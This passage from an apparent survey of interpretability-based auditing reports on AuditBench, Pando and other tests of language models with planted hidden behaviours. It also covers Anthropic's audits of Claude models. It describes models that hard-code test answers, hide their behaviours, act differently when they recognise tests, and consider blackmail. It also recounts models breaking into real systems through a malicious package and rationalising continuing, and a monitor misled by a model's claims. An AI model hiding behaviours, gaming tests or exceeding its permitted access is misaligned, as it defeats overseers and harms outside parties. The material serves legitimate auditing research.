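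Other researchers start from the dense model and make it sparse afterwards. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention patterns and reports no loss in prediction quality. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

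Each unit between A and B reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, so researchers can test it like any other node. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. After further training, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model, not counting GPT-2's original training.

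This makes the approach look much more practical, but the model being explained is again only an approximation of the original. Without the further training, the converted model's loss was 3.90. That training taught the model to predict text rather than imitate GPT-2, so it may have changed the mechanisms an auditor wanted to examine. Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion weights, but small errors have less chance to build up when only one matrix is replaced.

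Researchers can use a specially trained model to test their tools, even if it resembles no model in use. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, uses only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP at a time. Since each neuron's contribution is known exactly, they could check whether a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder recovers it. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the closest transcoder feature scored 0.71 on average and the closest autoencoder feature 0.47. A score of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the transcoder often missed the model's actual neurons by a wide margin.

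## Do internal tools help an auditor find a hidden behaviour? AuditBench and related tests

An auditor usually has to find a hidden behaviour before anyone can explain it with a circuit. To test whether internal tools help find one, researchers give an investigator a model with a planted behaviour, without revealing the behaviour, and compare the investigator's success with and without each tool. The most direct test of this kind is AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, and black-box tools did best on it.

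### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each to have one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in specific contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another, when given an impossible programming problem, hard-codes the answers to the test cases and presents the result as a complete solution.

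The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had supposedly appeared. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour. The milder method only showed the model answers that concealed the behaviour, while the stricter one also penalised answers that revealed it. Combining these methods gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

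The investigator was an agent built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The experiment had 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

Some of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the model. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the start of a reply and the model continues it. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. With *text completion*, it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes many varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once. Another black-box tool, Petri, supplies transcripts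 of automated test conversations.

The five white-box tools read or changed activations:

- A sparse autoencoder listed the features active on 50 general questions.
- The *logit lens* applied the unembedding to activations from an intermediate layer, which gives a rough idea of the words the model would produce if it stopped there.
- An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to interpret activations, described them in plain English.
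- Two steering vectors pushed the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

### Black-box tools did best

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The unscaffolded versions of the three best tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. Trying many different inputs was what helped.

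The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the model. On the easiest group of models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
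| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Activation oracles and the confession vector were the best of the five tools, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group as a whole.

The black-box tools also helped little with the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then trained more strictly not to disclose their hidden behaviour. On these models, no tool of either kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone.

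Some of the black-box success probably comes from how the team trained the models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models, which had learned their behaviour from text describing it. A model trained that way can reveal the behaviour by writing similar text. User sampling worked in a similar way. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, the model that favours Anthropic researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

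All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent had instructions to look for one. The scores therefore measure how often a tool helps find a planted behaviour, but not how often it would lead an auditor to report one in a model that has none.

### A sparse autoencoder that helped

One planted behaviour is scepticism about regulating AI, which appears when a user discusses specific legislation. On the version trained with documents and the milder method, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder.

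The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, although the questions were generic. This prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until it noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular. The features gave the agent a subject to ask about, but it found the behaviour itself through ordinary questions.

The agent did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. An auditor with those two black-box tools would have gained little from the autoencoder in this case.

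### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without raising the agent's success rate, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

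Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent spent its time on those. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with some behaviours. With it, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it, but found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without it.

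The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. On the model that hard-codes test answers, the autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. A feature's label names a topic, so the agent still had to guess what the model did wrong within that topic.

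A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so the low scores partly reflect Haiku 4.5's limits. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the output of the autoencoder and the activation oracle several times before an agent could use it. Any comparison of two tools therefore also depends on how much work went into presenting their results.

### When the model will not explain itself

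If a model describes its hidden rule when asked, a white-box tool can't add much. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test around this problem. They trained 720 copies of Google's Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car or whether to violate a safety policy. Each case had ten fields, such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on, and the rule used one to four of them.

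A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second language model applied that guess to the remaining 90 cases. The table gives the percentage of those decisions it predicted correctly.

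| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient method and relevance patching, a modified version of it, were the only internal methods that helped reliably. The gradient method measures how much a small change to each field would shift the model between "yes" and "no". When the model's own explanation was truthful, it was more useful than any internal method.

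The gains are smaller than they look. On the models with misleading explanations, a simple program with no access to the models' internals scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. The program considered only decision rules consistent with the ten examples and took a vote among them. But it knew what form the rule took, which an auditor of a real model would not.

Accuracy also understates what the gradient methods found. *Pando* separately scored how well the agent identified the fields in the rule, penalising both missed fields and wrongly included ones. On models with no explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The agent often knew that a risk estimate mattered but not whether the cut-off was 60 or 80, so it still got many cases wrong. The most important finding for an auditor might be that a model violates a policy only when logging is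 off, even without the exact cut-offs.

The researchers also examined why the other methods failed. The logit lens and the autoencoder mostly picked up which fields were present. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained at most 2.3% of the variation in their scores, compared with 56% for relevance patching. A model has to represent the colour of a car whether or not colour affects its decision, so an auditor who reads a list of active features can easily mistake a feature the model only represents for one it acts on.

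Circuit tracing, the method behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs, should in principle show what a model acts on, so its poor result matters for mechanistic case studies. But the agent only read the tool's output and ran no experiments, whereas the convincing evidence in the Haiku study came from swapping features and watching the answer change. The transcoders were also general-purpose and made before the models learned their rules, so they may have lacked features for those rules. The result is evidence against circuit tracing as a quick source of clues, but weaker evidence against using it in a careful study.

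To see whether better engineering would help, the team had an AI agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours. The agent improved on relevance patching by one or two points of accuracy.

### Traces of narrow training

Another study of planted behaviours had far better results with internal tools. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared each test model with the model it was made from. They ran both on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and calculated, for each of the first five token positions,

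δ = average of (activation after the extra training − activation before it)

When the researchers translated δ into words, the words often identified the subject of the training, even though the passages had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it wrote. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began like a cake-baking manual.

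The team gave these results to an agent built from GPT-5, which could also ask the models five questions, and tested it on 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. The agent identified the general subject of the training 91% of the time, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 questions and no internal information. The first agent got the details right 30% of the time, and the second 1%.

This seems to contradict AuditBench, but the auditor here had the original model to compare with. AuditBench's white-box tools examined the trained model alone.

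Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, and they do not present the result as good news for auditors. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by leaning towards baking whatever the text. When they removed this direction, the models got worse at predicting the special training data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in as much ordinary text as special text removed most of the trace, and their agents then mostly failed. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

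So the method may work well on a model trained further on one narrow subject, as companies and hobbyists often do with open models. It would probably not find a behaviour that emerged from a developer's main training, which covers thousands of subjects.

### How the test model was made

If narrow training makes a behaviour easy to read, tools that succeed on narrowly trained models may fail on other models. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* on 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They trained each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Any difference in a tool's success should then come from how the model learned the quirk.

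The success of the white-box tools varied widely, and no training method consistently produced the models whose quirks were easiest to find. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models. They identified it 10.8% of the time in models trained with the most realistic method, which repeated a stage of the model's original training with some of the data altered.

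Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models of a different design on the answers of "teacher" models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles succeeded on 16.3% of attempts with the students, though the students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers. They suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style, which left a signature in the teachers that the students did not inherit.

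Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons, it made activation oracles less successful in two, more successful in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, and nobody has fully explained the difference. These models had only about a billion weights, and the behaviours were trivial, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

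Training can also distort the results in the other direction, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning had also become easy to distinguish from the original's. One released model, trained to answer only yes or no, produced no explanation when prompted for one. *Pando* treats such a model as one that will not explain itself, but training may have reduced the model's ability to do so.

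The researchers retrained these models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. On the *Lottery* models, too, it worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest that some poor results for internal tools came from damaged test models. They recommend a simple repair, which is to blend the trained weights with the original ones:

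final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A lower q brings the model closer to the original and weakens the planted behaviour, so the researcher has to choose a compromise.

### Comparing a model with its relatives

The most successful internal methods need a reference model. An auditor may have no suitable reference for a leading developer's new model, because the version before the main training differs from the final model in many harmless ways. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes comparing the new model with a panel of other models instead.

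They train one sparse autoencoder on four models at once, which produces a shared list of features that researchers only have to label once. When a new model arrives, they fit a single matrix D that predicts its activations h from the panel's feature strengths z. Whatever the prediction misses is the residual:

residual = h − Dz

They then train a second autoencoder on the residual alone, to find features that the other models lack.

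Wu and Che tested this on Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion weights. They planted three unusual enthusiasms in each, including one for a fictional dessert brand and one for Ptolemy's theory of epicycles. The second autoencoder ranked the planted objective first in all six runs, and intervening on the residual features stopped the behaviour completely. Two conventional methods failed to rank it first on the Mistral model.

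However, the shared features left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% of Qwen's. Most of this unexplained variation is presumably harmless, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for could face a long list of features. The planted behaviours were also narrow additions, the kind that Minder and colleagues found easy to read.

The method also found some residual features in Qwen that nobody had planted. They were active on text that justified emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and limits on individual rights in the name of public order. Strengthening or weakening them changed how often Qwen refused political questions and how often it framed answers in terms of law and order, but had no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che caution that this finding describes Qwen relative to four particular models on particular prompts. The same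 features might look ordinary when compared with a different panel of models.

### Neurons as audit tools

An auditor may not need an autoencoder if the model's own neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in several specially trained models with the same neuron in the original. Some of the trained models had hidden triggers, some had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data, and others had picked up preferences from seemingly unrelated text. The researchers used the changed neurons to find the behaviour from the weights, without first finding a prompt that produced it. This helps when the trigger is rare, but the method again requires the original model.

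Neurons also worked as detectors of harmful text, generally better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

Some newer methods avoid naming features or neurons. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed collection of prompts and answers, which can make a hidden behaviour appear without its trigger. Nobody has yet compared this with other audit methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents did better on an auditing benchmark when they could read activations translated into prose.

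### Planted behaviours and unplanned ones

Researchers plant behaviours so that they know the right answer when they score a tool. A planted behaviour can closely resemble an unplanned one in the model's output but differ greatly inside the model. The *Lottery* results are the best evidence for this, since models that showed the same quirk at the same rate were easy or hard to interpret depending on how they were trained.

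The evidence suggests that current tests mostly make internal tools look more effective than they are. The tests often let the auditor compare the model with the original, and they use concentrated training that leaves a strong signal. The damage that Wang, Bau and Wallace found has the opposite effect for some tools. So does AuditBench's training against disclosure, since a model might freely describe an unplanned behaviour if somebody asked about it.

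The tests may overstate how well black-box tools work, too. Those tools did well on AuditBench partly because the models leaked their training material, and Llama 3.3 70B is an old model that isn't especially good at hiding anything. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports growing concern in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that black-box monitoring will get weaker. If it does, the ranking of tools on AuditBench could change even if white-box tools do not improve.

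### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

Most of the tools in these tests do not produce circuit explanations. An activation oracle describes an activation, a steering vector changes behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it, and a gradient score indicates which part of the input mattered. None of AuditBench's 13 configurations traced a circuit, so its results are weak evidence for or against case studies. *Pando* did include circuit tracing, in the limited form described above.

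These tests also measure only whether an investigator can find the behaviour. A case study can hardly help with that, because it starts from a behaviour that is already known. It could be useful afterwards, when the auditor wants to know what else triggers the behaviour or whether a repair has worked.

Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test whether it still gives the right answers. Shone and Dunlap checked this kind of repair in public models. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the models' neurons helped show how. Some methods seemed to work like a hidden trigger that the model had learned to respond to by answering badly. The low test scores were real, but an auditor who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

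## Looking inside production models before release and after incidents

A developer that audits a new model before release has no planted behaviour to check its findings against, unlike the researchers who built AuditBench. Since 2025, Anthropic has published several accounts of using internal methods in such audits, and in 2026 it used them to investigate models that had broken into real computer systems. Each time, Anthropic examined its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without the weights.

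### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios that each gave it a chance to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company's assistant that has been leaking techniques to students and can delete the evidence without leaving a log. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model did nothing wrong in any of the 100, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's answers described the situation as a test, so the lower rate might reflect a general improvement or better behaviour when the model recognises a test.

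The researchers looked for signs of this recognition inside the model by using a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version from the last phase of training with the finished model. Features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among those that strengthened most on the test scenarios, while hardly anything changed on ordinary documents.

To see whether such features affected behaviour, the researchers used them as steering vectors. They tried ten autoencoder features and four vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as

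vector = activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." − activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario."

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sentences share and leaves a direction that separates fiction from reality. The researchers then subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations at every token, which should weaken any representation of the scenario as fictional.

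| Test | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 scenarios, every vector made the model mention a test less often, but only some made it misbehave. Because a strong enough push in any direction might cause misbehaviour, the researchers also subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength as the other features. The random features reduced mentions of a test by a smaller amount and caused no misbehaviour. This control is less informative about the vectors made from prompt pairs, because their strengths varied.

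The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 vectors, on scenarios designed to tempt the model and at strengths the researchers had adjusted to make the effects visible, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. One hundred prompts are also too few to distinguish it from Sonnet 4's 11%, so the result does not show that the steered model was still better behaved. The sabotage test is better evidence of improvement, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of those cases.

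It is also unclear what the vectors removed. A vector might combine recognition of tests with ethical caution, so subtracting it would weaken both. The prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the leaking scenario, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering.

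To see whether the features matter when nobody is steering the model, the researchers checked 1,000 answers from the earlier version, which misbehaved often enough to study. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance.

This audit shifted a representation and measured the effect on behaviour. It did not explain how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its actions, though Anthropic suggests that circuit methods might do so in future. The audit still showed that the perfect score depended partly on the tests looking like tests. An auditor with only black-box access could have made the scenarios more realistic, but would have struggled to tell whether this had worked if the model did not mention its suspicions.

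Fortune (2025) reported that two outside organisations also helped evaluate the model's awareness of tests. Anthropic ran the steering experiments itself. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar outside project on models trained to act differently when tested. Researchers who train such a model know how it behaves outside tests, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour.

### Translating activations into prose

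Auditors use steering to test suspicions they already have, but a natural language autoencoder can lead them to new ones by turning activations into written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, after using it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The *reconstructor* reads only that text and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the average of

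‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good reconstructions. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in early experiments some runs did produce garbled text. The team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 to prevent this. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

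### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The team suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

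In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which supported it by showing that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own earlier answer. This finding came closest to a mechanistic case study.

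The audit also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested but did not say so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

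Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this more widely by taking descriptions at 50 random points in each answer and counting the answer as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, although no answer mentioned a test. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

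Nobody can observe directly whether a model "suspects" a test, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, rose when they added a steering vector for being tested, and fell when they subtracted one. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were too small to be reliable.

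The percentages mean little on their own. If one description in a thousand referred to a test by mistake, independently of the others, then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of answers would count as aware. The measure can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model stated it openly. And some descriptions counted as aware because they named a benchmark. Recognising the format of an exam question doesn't mean that a model behaves differently because of it.

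### Whether the descriptions are invented

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a prompt about a rhyming couplet, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the passage, but had no equivalent way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

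The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer things that are not in the activation. From traces of blackmail and an engineer's affair, it could infer that the scene was a safety test. The checks on evaluation awareness do not fully exclude this. A more realistic prompt would also give the verbaliser fewer clues for that inference, and adding a vector for "testing" puts the idea into the activation even if it was not there before.

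The best answer to this objection comes from experiments that edited the descriptions. In one, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the answer. But this was a toy problem, and the original behaviour did not seem reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

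The team also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Other researchers had trained it to do whatever it expected an automated grader to reward, including adding chocolate to recipes. An investigating agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the autoencoder and in under 3% without it, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual habits but never the motive behind them.

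The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which parts of those transcripts to have described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and autoencoders for several open models. Outsiders can test the method on those models, but they can't use them to check the findings about Opus 4.6.

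### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method followed in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists single words that an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. It improves on the logit lens, one of the AuditBench tools, which works only if the middle layers use the same directions as the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation h with a matrix J, a different one for each layer. Leaving out normalisation, and with U for the unembedding,

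logit lens: scores = U h

Jacobian lens: scores = U J h

To calculate J, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation would change the final vectors at that position and later ones. They averaged the results over positions in 1,000 samples of text.

The averaging separates what an activation represents from how one prompt uses it. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every prompt, and raises the score of "eight" by 3 only in the quarter of prompts that ask about legs. The average effects are 1 for "spider" and 0.75 for "eight", so the lens ranks "spider" first. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a public demonstration on open models, uses a similar question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model can answer it without writing the intermediate step, "spider".

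In safety tests of Claude models, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that did not appear in the answers. Removing the directions for these words sometimes led to harmful behaviour, as steering had in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The lens has no entry for concepts that take more than one token to write, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

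Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some token positions produce very noisy measurements that spoil the average. The J++ lens therefore sorts activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words and traces effects backwards through the network with a different rule, taken from the R-lens, an earlier refinement. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

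Outside checks of the original lens have had mixed results. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication, found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Such old, small models may have little of the hidden reasoning the lens is meant to show, but the result casts doubt on the claim that the lens generally corrects for differences between layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens a straightforward upgrade, but notes that it finds the quantities a model represents and reveals little about how the model computes them. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an outside engineer's analysis, estimates that monitoring a small set of words while a model writes would require almost no extra computation.

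### What the models represented during real break-ins

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

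Investigators wanted to know whether the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that the models had acted on this kind of false belief. In September, Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from the models' written reasoning alone.

Most of the evidence for this change came from black-box experiments. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, it classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. In its original reasoning, it had clearly reached that conclusion for only 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from the moment it was about to commit to the attack, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went ahead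 about as often. It abandoned the original route only when given a message that unambiguously placed the host on the public internet.

The researchers then looked for doubts the model had not written down. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), natural language autoencoders produced descriptions that called it real. A second tool, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

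Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. Interpreting the 19% would require knowing how often the same descriptions appear when an exercise really is simulated. The word "real" may also describe what was on the screen. One description said that a real payment page had loaded, which the model could represent without concluding that a real company was behind it. As the *Pando* tests showed, a model can represent information that does not affect its decision.

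Internal evidence was even less decisive on whether the models were making excuses. In 4% of the answers where Mythos 5 told researchers that its actions were harmless, the descriptions consistently referred to rationalisation. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description like "building a justification for continuing" might just summarise the text.

An internal research model broke into another organisation's system after its assigned target shut down. Researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, it said it would not but then carried on with the task. Ten of these showed a stable sign of rationalisation, and Anthropic found none in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison group was only the 15 other answers to the same question, Anthropic would have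 had nearly an even chance of finding none there even if such signs were equally common in both groups. In the model's original reasoning, the internal tools found one consistent sign of rationalisation, but no hidden representation of the environment as real.

For Claude Opus 4.7, researchers mainly wanted to know whether the model treated the attack as authorised. The model had already written in its reasoning that the target was a real website. The researchers reran it with different pieces of evidence added and recorded how often it went on to interact with the site.

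| Added evidence | Runs that continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct instruction forbidding access | 0% |

These experiments explained more about Opus 4.7's behaviour than any reading of its internals did. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when researchers removed the model's claims about a simulation, and only about 1% when the system could read those claims.

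The internal tools read representations but did not trace the mechanism behind any of the attacks or show what in training had caused the behaviour. Anthropic looked for causes in training by comparing models and searching training records. It found no single cause, though extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

To allow an outside check, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can read additional transcripts and talk to staff, who may share confidential information.

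Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. Tools that inspect a model's internals could not have filled this gap in testing, because a model produces activations only for inputs it is run on.

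## What the cases have in common, and the objections to relying on them

The seven cases run from a one-layer network that does sums to commercial models that have broken into real computer systems.

| Model and size | Behaviour | Main check | Left unexplained | Labour | What an auditor learned beyond test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, about 120 million weights | Choosing the right name | Reversing the signal from four heads reversed the answer | The MLPs; about 85% of the model's errors | Manual, head by head | A name's position matters more than the name itself |
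| One-layer transformer, over 200,000 weights | Adding modulo 113 | Removing single frequencies; comparing a formula with every answer | 5% of the variation in the logits; how the neurons compute their outputs | Manual | The method starts to form long before test scores rise |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | Picking the letter of the right answer | Patching 45 components; trying new answer labels | How the model knows which answer is right | "Very labor intensive" | A hint about why digit labels cause trouble |
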